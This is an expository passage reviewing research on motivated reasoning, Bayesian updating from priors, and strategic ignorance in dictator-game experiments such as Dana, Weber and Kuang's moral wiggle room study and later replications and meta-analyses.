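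The model covers two of the three sources of ambiguity that the sports fans and the enzyme test illustrated. The first is a noisy measurement, which can leave the unbiased probability near the middle, as with the striped patches. The second arises when experts agree on a measurement but disagree about what it means. Caplin and Leahy suggest that the person in their model may then be choosing which expert to believe. The experiments described above provide little evidence about this second case, since none of them kept the data the same while varying how much experts disagreed about them.

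Some of the model's predictions have weaker support than the one about uncertainty. In the formula, people with more at stake distort their beliefs more. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, use this to explain why information campaigns often fail to persuade people to pay for preventive health care. The best outcome for a person is to skip the treatment and have the illness turn out to be mild, so she exaggerates the chance that it will be mild. But when Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10p to £5, participants felt more anxious, yet the accuracy gap grew by only about 3 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a 1-point decrease to a 6-point increase, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a moderate one.

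The model accounts for the effect of payments for accuracy better than an older one by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker. It assumes that only the mental strain of ignoring the evidence limits wishful thinking, and that people don't consider the mistakes a false belief may later cause. In the older model, those mistakes limit wishful thinking, so a larger bonus for accuracy should reduce it. Larger bonuses had no such effect in the first three pattern experiments.

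People may also care about how long they'll be able to keep a pleasant belief. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, describe a 2022 finding by the economist Christoph Drobner, whose participants received news about how they had done on an IQ test. They responded more to good news than to bad only if they did not expect to find out the truth. Those who knew they would learn their relative performance at the end of the experiment treated good and bad news alike. If that result holds up, the same unclear evidence can produce a bias in one group and none in another.

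### A model of choosing a standard

Exley's participants could act selfishly without believing anything false. Ridout's model is meant for such cases. It describes a person who has a true preference, which may be selfish, and a set of standards that she thinks a good and reasonable person might use to rank the options. She limits herself to options that rank first under at least one of these standards, and chooses the one she likes most.

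Ridout illustrates this with a 1979 experiment by Melvin Snyder and his colleagues. Participants could watch a film in an empty room or in a room with a person in a wheelchair. They typically joined the other person when both rooms showed the same film and chose the empty room when the films were different.

A participant might want to avoid the stranger and like film 1 slightly more than film 2. If film 1 is showing in both rooms, no reason she finds respectable would favour the empty room, so she joins the stranger. If the empty room is showing film 2 instead, a good person might choose it because they prefer that film. She can now sit alone and attribute the choice to her taste in films, even though she prefers film 1.

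The model rules out some choices, even when it allows many standards. Suppose the same participant could also watch film 1 alone, in addition to watching film 1 with the stranger or film 2 alone. She would most like to watch film 1 alone, but every respectable standard still ranks that below watching film 1 with the stranger. According to the model, she'll watch film 2 alone. If she watched film 1 alone instead, her choices would contradict the model.

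The third source of ambiguity is an unclear standard. Ridout also applies the model to an experiment by Ismael Rodriguez-Lara and Luis Moreno-Garrido, in which participants earned money by answering test questions at randomly assigned rates of pay. One member of each pair then divided the pair's joint earnings. Three rules for dividing the money were defensible, and each group of participants favoured the one that suited it. Those with few correct answers and a low rate tended to favour equal shares, while those with many correct answers and a high rate favoured dividing the money according to earnings. Participants who had done well at a low rate wanted to divide it by the number of correct answers, ignoring the rates.

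More ambiguity adds to the standards a person can respectably use, which can widen her choice of acts but not narrow it. It changes what she does only if a new standard supports an act she prefers to those she could already justify. This could explain why Garcia and colleagues found no extra effect of unknown odds. If an ordinary dislike of risk had already given participants a good enough excuse to keep their money, a second excuse would have made no difference. For some of Haisley and Weber's dictators, however, a hopeful view of the unknown odds may have provided an excuse that a plain 50% lottery did not.

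It is often hard to tell which model describes a given person. Caplin and Leahy point out that someone with distorted beliefs can make the same choices as someone with accurate beliefs and different tastes, so researchers need to measure beliefs as well as choices. A person who refuses to give to a risky charity may have convinced herself that the donation would be wasted, or she may know the odds and have found a respectable reason to keep the money. Better information about the odds could change her mind only if she has deceived herself about them.

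## Is it motivation, or reasonable updating from prior beliefs?

People can have good reasons to doubt unwelcome evidence, so measuring their beliefs doesn't settle whether a wish has distorted them. If a colleague reports that a new drug cures the common cold, a doctor who knows about decades of failed trials will look hard for a mistake. She would check much less if he reported that the drug had failed. Her asymmetric scrutiny comes from what she knows about past trials rather than from a wish, and she may even hope that he is right.

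Most people want their existing beliefs to be true, so on contested topics the two explanations usually predict the same behaviour. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace this objection at least to a 1993 paper by Jonathan Koehler. Someone who holds a belief because she wants it to be true responds to new information much like someone who holds it because of strong earlier evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that for this reason the usual experiments on political bias often can't show that a motive caused it.

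### Two honest readers of one report

Bayes' rule is the formula for combining new evidence with a prior belief, which is the probability a person gave a claim before seeing that evidence. Suppose half of all studies on coffee are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are so badly run that their results are no better than a coin toss. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that coffee damages the heart, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Neither drinks coffee or cares about the answer. Then a new study reports that coffee damages the heart.

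Ann thinks that a sound study had a 90% chance of reporting damage and a worthless one had a 50% chance. The result therefore makes her more confident that the study is sound (0.9 ÷ 1.4, or 64%). Ben thinks that a sound study had only a 10% chance of reporting damage, so he becomes less confident in it (0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 17%).

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that coffee is harmful, before the study | 90% | 10% |
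| Chance that the study is sound, after seeing its result | 64% | 17% |
| Chance that coffee is harmful, after the study | 96% | 25% |

Ann and Ben have both followed Bayes' rule exactly. Ben now has good reason to go through the methods line by line, since he thinks the study is probably worthless. If it had found no damage, he would have trusted it and Ann would have doubted it. An observer who saw only their ratings could easily conclude that both were biased.

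Ben does at least move towards the study's conclusion, from 10% to 25%. But the size of that move depends on the assumption that half of all studies are sound, and in real life nobody knows the true share. If Ben assumed only one study in ten was sound, he would move only to 12%. Little and Nunnari point out that even if we know a person's beliefs before and after reading a report, we can't tell whether the change was rational unless we also know how informative the report was. A motivated reader can exploit the same uncertainty by choosing the assumption that suits him.

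The objection explains how Ben treats the study given his prior, but not where the prior came from. He may have reached 10% by dismissing earlier studies that he disliked. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying new issues. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values affect beliefs about facts, notes that people have no meaningful priors on such issues. If political opponents still disagree about the evidence, their existing beliefs on the issue can't be the reason, although broader beliefs, such as beliefs about which experts to trust, still could be.

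*Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) challenges the objection in another way. In four studies, people were sceptical of good evidence against their preferred beliefs, and they counted anecdotes or one non-expert's opinion as evidence when these supported what they wanted to believe. Ann's example shows that it can be rational to trust a source more when it agrees with you, but it is harder to justify counting an anecdote as evidence only when it supports the belief you prefer.

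### Messages that carry no information

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022) avoids the problem by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. Participants answered factual questions with numerical answers, mostly about politics. One question gave the US murder and manslaughter rate as 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave their median belief, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

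A computer then chose a source at random, either "True News," which always told the truth, or "Fake News," which never did. The source told the participant that the answer was either greater or less than her guess, and she estimated the chance that the message came from True News.

Suppose a participant's median guess is 55, so she thinks the real figure has a 50% chance of being higher. True News sends a "greater" message if the figure is higher, and Fake News sends one if it is lower, so by her own estimate each source had a 50% chance of sending "greater." The likelihood ratio is 1, and she should trust a "greater" message as much as a "less" message. This holds however strong her political views are, because the message compares the real figure with her own guess.

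Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed the attention checks, and the main analysis used the 897 who preferred one party to the other. On average, they thought a message favouring their own party's view was 9 percentage points more likely to be true than a message against it. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics and larger among strong partisans. Participants trusted messages favouring their party's view more than messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, and trusted messages against it less.

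They also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political questions. People whose first guess was too favourable to their side heard from Fake News that the truth was even more favourable, and they tended to believe it.

Participants lost few points for errors of this size. Someone who thought the two sources were equally likely but reported a 60% chance of True News lost an average of only 1 point out of 100 on that question. Participants could have been cheering for their party without believing what they reported. But half of them gave a second guess to each question, and these participants were more likely to follow the message when it favoured their party. A participant who only wanted to cheer could have done so with her first guess and would have had no reason to move further in her second.

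The design depends on people reporting their real median. Someone who gave a hasty first answer and then reached a more partisan one on further thought would wrongly appear biased. Thaler found no sign that participants spent longer on messages they welcomed. The result also held among participants whose guess lay exactly halfway between their own upper and lower estimates, for whom confusion about medians should matter less. A preregistered replication a year later gave the same result. The sample was mostly Democratic, though, and real news seldom arrives as a message about one's own guess that may or may not be true.

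### Assigning the motive

Experimenters can also give people a new motive. Tyler Hubeny and two colleagues gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* Participants then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece". They more readily accepted statements that flattered their team. Because assignment was random, the teams had about the same prior knowledge on average, so prior knowledge can't explain the difference. Some participants may have just played along with their assigned team.

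In the experiments with striped patterns and electric shocks by Engelmann and colleagues, participants would have lost money by giving answers they did not believe. Bayesians rely more on their priors when the evidence is weak, so a bias that grows with ambiguity can arise without any motive. Such a bias is better evidence of motive in these experiments, because the threatening direction kept changing and participants had no prior reason to expect a harmless pattern.

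A Bayesian could still make more mistakes about one kind of pattern than the other, but if she knows her error rates, she will allow for them, and her beliefs will be right on average. Half the patterns in the shock experiment were threatening, so a Bayesian's stated chance of having seen a threatening one should average 50%. Participants' answers averaged 48.6%. The shortfall is small but statistically significant, and it is in the direction of wishful thinking.

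Wishful thinking persisted even when it was expensive. When participants could earn £8 for a correct answer, they identified 60% of the patterns that threatened a loss of money, compared with 71% in rounds with no threat. The difference cost them an expected 87p, or roughly ten minutes' pay. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people may be able to deceive themselves without difficulty up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, and not at all beyond it. That would explain why larger bonuses helped only when extra effort, such as counting dots, made the evidence clearer.

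People also differed in how prone they were to the bias. Participants' scores in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their scores in the other half, and some people consistently leaned towards the threatening answer.

Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, tested how people interpret an observation with two competing explanations. Participants saw two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y filled with purple and orange balls. A computer picked a cart and an urn, then showed them one ball from it. A colour could point to urn X if the ball came from one cart and to urn Y if it came from the other. Participants then estimated the chance that the computer had picked urn X. In one part of the experiment they earned the same whichever urn it was, and in the other they earned more if it was X.

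The higher payment raised participants' estimates for urn X by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. Most participants weighed both carts, as Bayes' rule requires, and their estimates rose by just 0.5 points. But about 17% seemed to settle on whichever cart best explained the ball and ignore the other, and their estimates rose by 8.4 points. A small bias towards the preferred answer can make these participants switch from one explanation to the other, while it only slightly changes the weights used by someone who averages the two. Qiao also expected these participants to be more biased when the two carts explained the ball almost equally well. The difference was in that direction but was not statistically significant.

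Little and Nunnari varied the order of information, which let them use more natural information. A Bayesian should reach the same belief whichever of two pieces of information comes first. But if learning which side she is on gives someone a motive, it should affect her more when she learns it before the other evidence. In their first experiment, they told people which party's politicians had endorsed a ballot proposition, either before or after giving reasons for or against it. An endorsement from a person's own party had more than twice the influence of a favourable reason, but its influence was no greater when it came first. Participants may therefore have treated the endorsement as useful information about the proposition. Both parties had supporters and opponents of these propositions, so people may also have cared little about which side was right.

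In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those assigned to argue against. When people knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Having to argue a case thus seems to change how people take in the facts, and the timing matters, as it did for Tetlock's warnings.

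### Good news is not enough

If people believed whatever made them happy, they would also trust good news about strangers. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2022) used the same true-or-fake design to ask more than 1,500 people about topics such as infant mortality and the share of children who survive leukaemia.

| Message | How much more participants trusted it than the opposite message | Standard error |
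|---|---|---|
| Good news about the world | −0.2 points | 0.7 |
| News that favoured their party | 5.3 points | 0.8 |
| News that they had done well in the experiment | 8.5 points | 2.7 |

A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of good news runs from −1.6 to 1.2 points, so any effect is much smaller than the one for politics. In a separate survey, most people expected good news of this kind to make others happier but did not expect it to bias them. The bias seems to require a more personal stake, such as a person's self-image or loyalty to a group.

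A financial stake doesn't always produce wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues ran a fifth experiment with 600 people, in which half could lose 50p from an initial £16 whenever a certain pattern appeared, and the rest could gain 50p whenever the other pattern appeared. The possible earnings were the same. Participants facing losses were 14 points less accurate at identifying the patterns that lost them money, which is consistent with wishful thinking. Those who could gain money showed the opposite bias and were about 5 points better at identifying the patterns that paid nothing. Earlier laboratory studies mostly offered gains, which may be why so many of them found little wishful thinking.

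Researchers have most often tested for motivated reasoning by looking for asymmetric updating, which means changing one's mind more after good news than after equally strong bad news. Typically, a participant estimates the chance that she scored in the top half on a test, then gets a hint that is correct, say, three times in four. Bayes' rule gives the right response to each hint. Thaler lists three papers that found a stronger response to good news and five that did not. Participants in such experiments generally respond too little to any news, which can hide a small difference between their responses to good and bad news.

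The objection has also cast some doubt on earlier evidence. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported that people who learned the true risk of misfortunes changed their estimates less when the news was bad. Critics have since argued that ordinary Bayesian updating could produce this pattern.

A 2025 study by Hu and Papadokonstantaki, which Qiao reviews, fits least well with the idea that ambiguity increases bias. Participants received feedback about themselves, and the asymmetry was strongest when they knew how accurate the feedback was and absent when its accuracy was ambiguous. Perhaps people largely ignore feedback of unknown quality, whether good or bad. In any case, ambiguity doesn't increase every kind of motivated reasoning.

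### Why a bet can misstate a belief

Economists often measure beliefs by offering people bets, but this can mismeasure the beliefs of someone who has a stake in the outcome. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together.

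Suppose money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovers. A bet that pays out if he recovers is then twice as attractive to her as the odds alone would make it. A researcher who ignores this will infer from her choices that she puts his chance of recovery at about 18% (0.2 ÷ 1.1), and she will look like a wishful thinker even though she still believes it is 10%.

People can also appear too pessimistic without motivated reasoning. In the fifth experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, participants who reported that no gain was coming could still win the accuracy bonus if they were right, so this answer offered some insurance against disappointment. This may explain the apparent pessimism, which was small and not significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving.

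Tsakas proposes asking about something in which the woman has no separate stake. Suppose she knows that her husband was equally likely to receive an experimental drug or a placebo. The researcher asks her how likely it is that he received the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he took, so bets on that question should reveal what she thinks. If she answers 25% and 56%, Bayes' rule implies that she gives him a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is her original belief. The method assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule, which a motivated reasoner may not do. Tsakas notes that researchers could correct for this with more data on how she updates.

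### Knowing about the bias and approving of it

Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people sometimes admit that moral motives affect their beliefs. In their first two studies, 122 and 225 American adults considered propositions such as whether God exists, whether people have free will and whether genetically modified food is safe. Participants felt more justified in a belief if they thought it was morally good to hold, even after the researchers accounted for how much evidence participants thought they had. By itself this is weak evidence of bias, since a survey may not capture all of a person's reasons.

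People usually notice bias in others more than in themselves, but that difference disappeared when Cusimano and Lombrozo gave participants a moral reason to be biased. Some of what Cusimano and Lombrozo call bias is also open to dispute, such as demanding more evidence before accepting a morally risky belief, which criminal courts do deliberately.

People who approve of bias may also be more likely to show it. Jettinghoff found a self-serving bias among people who thought it acceptable for social and emotional goals to influence factual beliefs, but not among people who disagreed, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even the people who said they cared only about evidence were more willing to accept anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral reason to want the conclusion.

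### What would show motive in a real case?

Suppose a scientist at a coffee company rejects a study linking coffee to heart disease. Her salary gives her a motive to reject it, but she may also know more about coffee than the researchers who ran it. Comparing her with independent scientists doesn't show which explains her rejection, because people who already think coffee is safe may be more willing to work for a coffee company.

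It would help to know what she thought of the study's methods before she saw the result. *Of preferences and priors* describes four studies with 4,010 participants. Some judged the quality of a politically relevant study before learning its result, and others judged it afterwards. Preferences and prior beliefs each biased the ratings of those who knew the result. The two need to be measured separately, because even someone with no preference, like Ben, would have rated the coffee study lower once he knew its result.

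A record of her work would reveal even more. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which examines how AI systems analyse data, requires stronger evidence for motivated reasoning than for an effect of prior beliefs. That evidence must show the steps of the analysis, including whether the analyst searches more after an unwelcome result or accepts a different statistical method depending on the answer it gives. For the coffee scientist, that could mean checking whether she had accepted an equally small sample in a study that found coffee harmless. If she had, Ben's defence might still apply, since he would also trust the welcome study more. His defence would be much less plausible if she had written down beforehand that a sample of that size was large enough, whatever the result.

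Another test is whether her predictions improve over many studies. An honest scientist can start with a mistaken prior, but she should correct it as results come in. If her forecasts keep erring in her employer's favour long after the evidence should have changed her mind, a prior belief no longer explains them well. A single published verdict, including a company's report on its own product, rarely contains enough information for any of these tests.

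## Why do people choose not to know?

In the experiments described so far, people saw the evidence, and those who disliked it needed an acceptable reason to discount it. Someone who never looks at the evidence doesn't need such a reason, because if she doesn't know how her choice will affect another person, she can do what she prefers and still think of herself as considerate.

### One free click

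*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested this with a dictator game that had two options. Option A always paid the dictator $6 and option B always paid $5. The other person's payment depended on which of two versions of the game the pair was playing.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Dictator $6, receiver $1 | Dictator $6, receiver $5 |
| Option B | Dictator $5, receiver $5 | Dictator $5, receiver $1 |

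In the baseline condition, all the dictators played version 1 and could see both people's payments. They could take $6 and leave the receiver $1, or give up a dollar so that each of them got $5. Of these dictators, 74% gave up the dollar, although they played only once and never learned who the receiver was.

In the hidden information condition, dictators saw only their own payments. They knew that the two versions were equally likely and could find out which one they were playing by clicking a button, at no cost. Spiekermann reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of them chose A.

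Not clicking earned the dictators nothing, as the average payments for each way of playing make clear.

| What the dictator does | Dictator's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|
| Looks, then chooses whichever option gives the receiver $5 | $5.50 | $5 |
| Looks, then chooses A regardless | $6 | $3 |
| Doesn't look, chooses A | $6 | $3 |
| Doesn't look, chooses B | $5 | $3 |

A dictator who takes A without looking produces the same payments as one who looks and takes A anyway. A purely selfish person has no financial reason to avoid the button, and someone who would give up a dollar to help the receiver has a good reason to click it. Economists had often explained generosity in these games by assuming that people care only about how much each person gets. That assumption can't explain why so many people who would have been generous if they had seen the payments chose not to look.

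A is a reasonable choice for a dictator who doesn't look, because it pays the dictator a dollar more and both options give the receiver $3 on average. The harm comes from not looking, which costs the receiver an average of $2 compared with a dictator who looks and chooses the kinder option. Two dictators chose B without looking, presumably to be fair. Both were playing version 2, so each gave up a dollar and cost the receiver $4.

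Larson and Capra (2009) break down the original paper's results by version in their comment, *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. In version 1, where the dictator's and receiver's interests conflict, their percentages correspond to the following numbers of people.

| Dictators playing version 1 | Chose A |
|---|---|
| Saw all the payments from the start | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| Could look, and did | 2 of 8 (25%) |
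| Could look, and didn't | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Could look, both groups together | 10 of 16 (63%) |

In the original experiment, selfish choices rose from 26% to 63% when dictators could avoid the information. The sample was so small that a rough 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 5 to 67 percentage points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that being able to avoid the information made selfish choices more common, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

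### A slow hand and a second dictator

Dana, Weber and Kuang also tested two other excuses. In their plausible deniability condition, dictators could see all the payments in version 1, but a computer would choose at random if they took too long. The receiver could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen. Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues (2010) write in *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* that the timer allowed ample time to decide, yet it cut off 7 of the 29 dictators. Of the 22 who chose in time, 12 (55%) took A, about twice the baseline rate. These dictators knew exactly how A would affect the receiver, and their excuse was that the receiver might blame the computer.

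In the shared responsibility condition, two dictators each chose between A and B, and the selfish outcome occurred only if both chose A. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post, compares this to Bob and Alice choosing ice cream when they will both get vanilla unless both choose chocolate. If Alice wants vanilla, she should choose it, because her choice matters only if Bob chooses chocolate, and in that case it decides the flavor. By the same logic, a dictator who wants a fair outcome should still choose B. But dictators chose A more often than in the baseline.

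In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) argue that this two-dictator condition doesn't fit the original definition of moral wiggle room. A receiver who gets the low payment knows that both dictators chose it, so the dictators have hidden nothing. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues think a more likely cause of the dictators' choices is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when somebody else could also have acted.

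The timer excuse seems not to work when people are responding to something the other person has done. Van der Weele and colleagues added the timer, which lets a computer decide if a player waits too long, to two games. In one, the first player could send money to the second, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided whether to return a share. In the other, the first player could take money from the second, who could pay to punish the theft. The timer had no detectable effect on repayment or punishment, and the computer made only 2 of 256 decisions. With 64 second players in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on behaviour, but if people had wanted the computer to decide for them, it would have cut off far more of them. People may feel that they owe something to a person who has trusted them, an obligation that a dictator does not have to a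 stranger.

### How well the result has held up

Larson and Capra worried that clicking to reveal the receiver's payments takes a little effort and delays payment. People also tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. They therefore gave each dictator two folders that took the same effort to open, one labelled as revealing the receiver's payments and the other as not revealing them. Dictators took their money from envelopes in private, so even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what.

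In this setting, 53% of dictators opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and all of them chose A. In version 1, 22% of the dictators who could avoid the information chose B, compared with 78% of those who saw the payments from the start. The receivers were not fooled when Larson and Capra asked them to guess the dictators' motives. One wrote that a dictator might want "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person". This experiment was even smaller than the original, with about nine dictators in each group of the main comparison.

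Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated the game with 222 people and found an effect similar in size to the original, which had 51 dictators. Their replication of Exley's experiment on risky donations was less successful. People still undervalued a risky donation when their own money was at stake, but by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 9.8 in Exley's experiment, and they did not become significantly more willing to take risks with their own payments.

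The same participants took part in more than one of these experiments, so Ahumada and colleagues could check whether some people look for excuses in general. They found no sign of this, as people who avoided information were no more likely than others to use risk as an excuse. Perhaps anyone can use an excuse that happens to suit them, or people feel they can use only so many in one session.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis that pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people from many studies using variations of this game. Forty percent avoided easily available information about how their actions would affect others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when researchers provided it. The ignorance rate is close to the original 44%, but the fall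 in altruism is less than half the original 37 points.

Ignorance rates vary widely around the average. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) gives rates for 14 of the articles in the meta-analysis, ranging from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%. Altogether, 1,492 of 3,332 people stayed ignorant. The review and the meta-analysis draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

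Some experiments have found no effect. Grossman and Hua list null results from Norwegian samples, donation decisions and games involving trust. Balafoutas, Sandakov and Zhuravleva (2021) report another in *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game*. Nobody has a good explanation for why the effect appears in some experiments but not others.

### Avoiding the facts or failing to notice them

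A dictator who doesn't click may simply not be paying attention. Grossman and Hua accept that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable share of the ignorance in these experiments.

The strong effect of defaults seems to support this. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when dictators stayed ignorant unless they asked to see the payments, less common when they had to choose one or the other, and least common when they saw the payments unless they declined. In another experiment, ignorance fell substantially when dictators first decided whether to look and then chose between A and B on a separate screen, though in a third the layout made almost no difference. Grossman and Hua also report that small changes in wording during pilot studies had very large effects. If people had a firm wish not to know, such details should matter less.

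But inattention can't be the whole explanation. *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas*, a working paper by Grossman and Joël van der Weele, reports that many people looked at the receiver's payments after making their choice but not before. They knew the information was available and were curious about it, but they didn't want it while it could still affect their decision. Some people even paid to stay ignorant, which inattention can't explain.

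Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when being fair costs them less, while van der Weele (2013), in *Inconvenient Truths*, found that the amount the receiver could gain made little difference. Someone who wanted to help would look more often when the receiver had more to gain. The pattern makes more sense if people who avoid the information are thinking mainly about what being fair could cost them.

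Some of the 40% in the meta-analysis were therefore probably distracted or confused, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on strategic ignorance in these experiments. The experiments with payment and timing show that strategic ignorance exists, but not what share of the 40% it accounts for.

### People who look and people who are told

People who choose to look at the payments may differ from people who see them automatically. If selfish people tend to avoid the information, those who choose to look should be more generous than those who see it automatically, but if people miss the button at random, the two groups should behave alike.

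In the 2007 experiment, people who looked and people who were told behaved alike, with 25% and 26% choosing A. In Larson and Capra's experiment, people who looked seemed more selfish, with 60% choosing A compared with 22% of those who were told. But only 13 people across the two experiments looked and found themselves in version 1, so a real difference in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed. Larson and Capra suggest that some people felt free to look and still take the $6 because the receiver would not know they had looked.

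If people who choose to look are more generous, that would suggest that at least some avoidance is not random. But it wouldn't prove that selfish people avoid information, because looking could itself make people more generous. Someone who has gone out of her way to learn the facts may feel more obliged to act on them.

The 2007 figures show that not everyone who avoided the information was selfish to begin with. Among 100 dictators behaving at the original rates, 26 would choose A if told the payments, and 44 would not look if given the choice. Even if all 26 selfish people were among those 44, the other 18 would have chosen B if they had known the payments. If 25% of the 56 who looked were selfish, as in the experiment, they would account for 14 of the 26, leaving 12 selfish people among the 44 and 32 who would have been fair.

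An estimated 41% to 73% of the people who avoided the information would have acted fairly if they had seen it. This estimate assumes that looking doesn't change how generous a person is, and it relies on rates from a small experiment. If it is roughly right, strategic ignorance considerably affects people who would normally behave well, and giving them the information would make many of them act more fairly.

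### What not looking says about a person

Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or to others. In *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and van der Weele (2017) built a mathematical model of the dislike of appearing unfair to oneself. It relies on self-signalling, the idea that people infer what they are like partly from their own actions, much as an outsider would, because they can't observe their motives perfectly and may later forget why they acted as they did.

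Suppose a woman wants to think of herself as generous but would also like the extra dollar. If she looks and finds she is in version 1, she can take the $6 and have clear evidence that she is selfish, or choose B and keep her good opinion of herself but lose the dollar. If she doesn't look, she can take the $6 and believe she would have chosen B if she had known. Based on the figures above, her chance of being right is between 41% and 73%.

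Someone who avoids learning how her choice affects others has an excuse only because some people who would have been fair also fail to look. If only selfish people avoided looking, it would be as incriminating as openly taking money from a stranger. This may be partly why defaults matter. When people have to click to find out, many decent people never get around to it, so not clicking is weak evidence of selfishness. Actively choosing to stay ignorant is harder to explain away. Strategic ignorance would then tend to occur alongside inattention, because inattentive people make it harder to identify those who are avoiding the information on purpose.

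The model also fits the finding that, after choosing, people look at how their choice affected the receiver. If the woman chose A without knowing its effect, learning later that it hurt the receiver doesn't show that she would have chosen it knowingly.

It is less clear whether people are mainly trying to impress themselves or others. Larson and Capra's dictators acted in private, which suggests that self-image matters, although they may still have cared what an anonymous receiver would think. *Understanding moral wiggle room* (tho Pesch, 2023) describes an experiment in which Grossman tried to separate the two motives. He varied what other people could learn about a decision and how likely the decision was to take effect. He found evidence that people cared about others' opinions, but none that they cared about their self-image.

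Fahrenwaldt and colleagues trace some of the confusion to the original paper, which mentions excuses, feeling less compelled to give, and norms that seem less binding. These are different explanations, and an experiment that counts against one may not count against the others. The researchers propose separately measuring how much people expect their reputation to suffer, how acceptable they think a selfish choice would seem, and how guilty they expect to feel.

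If self-image is the main motive, moral pressure could backfire. Vu, who led the meta-analysis, suggests that moralistic language threatens people's self-image and so gives them more reason to avoid information. She recommends making the ethical option the default instead, but adds that this effect of moral pressure needs more systematic testing.

### Does fairness require less of people who don't know?

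Spiekermann and Weiss have a more charitable explanation. Some people may sincerely think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. A dictator who holds this view and doesn't look at the recipient's payoff is following her own standard, so her concern for fairness in the baseline was real.

This view has some support, since a dictator who doesn't know the version can't raise the receiver's average payment by choosing B. Many people also reason this way in ordinary life when they don't investigate the working conditions behind everything they buy. But the dictators could have found out the version with one click, and Spiekermann himself thinks people have a duty to inquire when it is that easy. A dictator who sincerely holds this view must believe both that ignorance excuses her and that she may stay ignorant on purpose.

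Most of the evidence for self-signalling also fits this explanation. If knowing the payments would create an obligation, a sincere dictator also has a reason to look only after she has chosen, or even to pay to stay ignorant. The effect of other people's opinions helps more in telling the two explanations apart. According to Grossman and Hua, learning what others expect can reduce ignorance, and Hua found that merely asking participants for their beliefs about others reduced it dramatically. If a settled personal standard produced the behaviour, a question about other people should not change it so much.

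A person can also sincerely hold a standard because it is convenient. In an experiment by James Konow, which Spiekermann describes, each participant filled ten envelopes. Konow credited the dictators with 55 to 75 cents per envelope and the receivers with 25 to 45 cents, and told everyone that the rates were arbitrary. The dictators then divided each pair's total and kept an average of 59%.

Konow then asked the same dictators to divide money between two other people with the same two rates. They had nothing to gain this time, but on average they still gave more to the person with the higher rate. People in a control group who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally. Some dictators had apparently come to believe in the rule that had just benefited them. Spiekermann points out that they may instead have identified with the person in their own former position.

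If the same thing happens in the game with the button, asking whether dictators are sincere won't settle the dispute. A dictator could honestly believe she has no duty to look, and believe it because looking might cost her a dollar.

### Painful news and generous ignorance

People also avoid information that creates no obligation to anyone. Someone at risk of an incurable inherited disease may decline a free genetic test to avoid the distress of knowing the result, rather than to avoid a reason to give up money, as the dictator does in a dictator game. Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein reviewed such behaviour in 2017, focusing particularly on people who avoid free and useful information even without a strategic reason.

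Dread of bad news and reluctance to be obliged by it predict different behaviour after the decision. A person who dreads bad news will usually go on dreading it, and may want it even less when it is too late to act. Some dictators looked at the information only after choosing, which suggests that they were avoiding the obligation more than the news.

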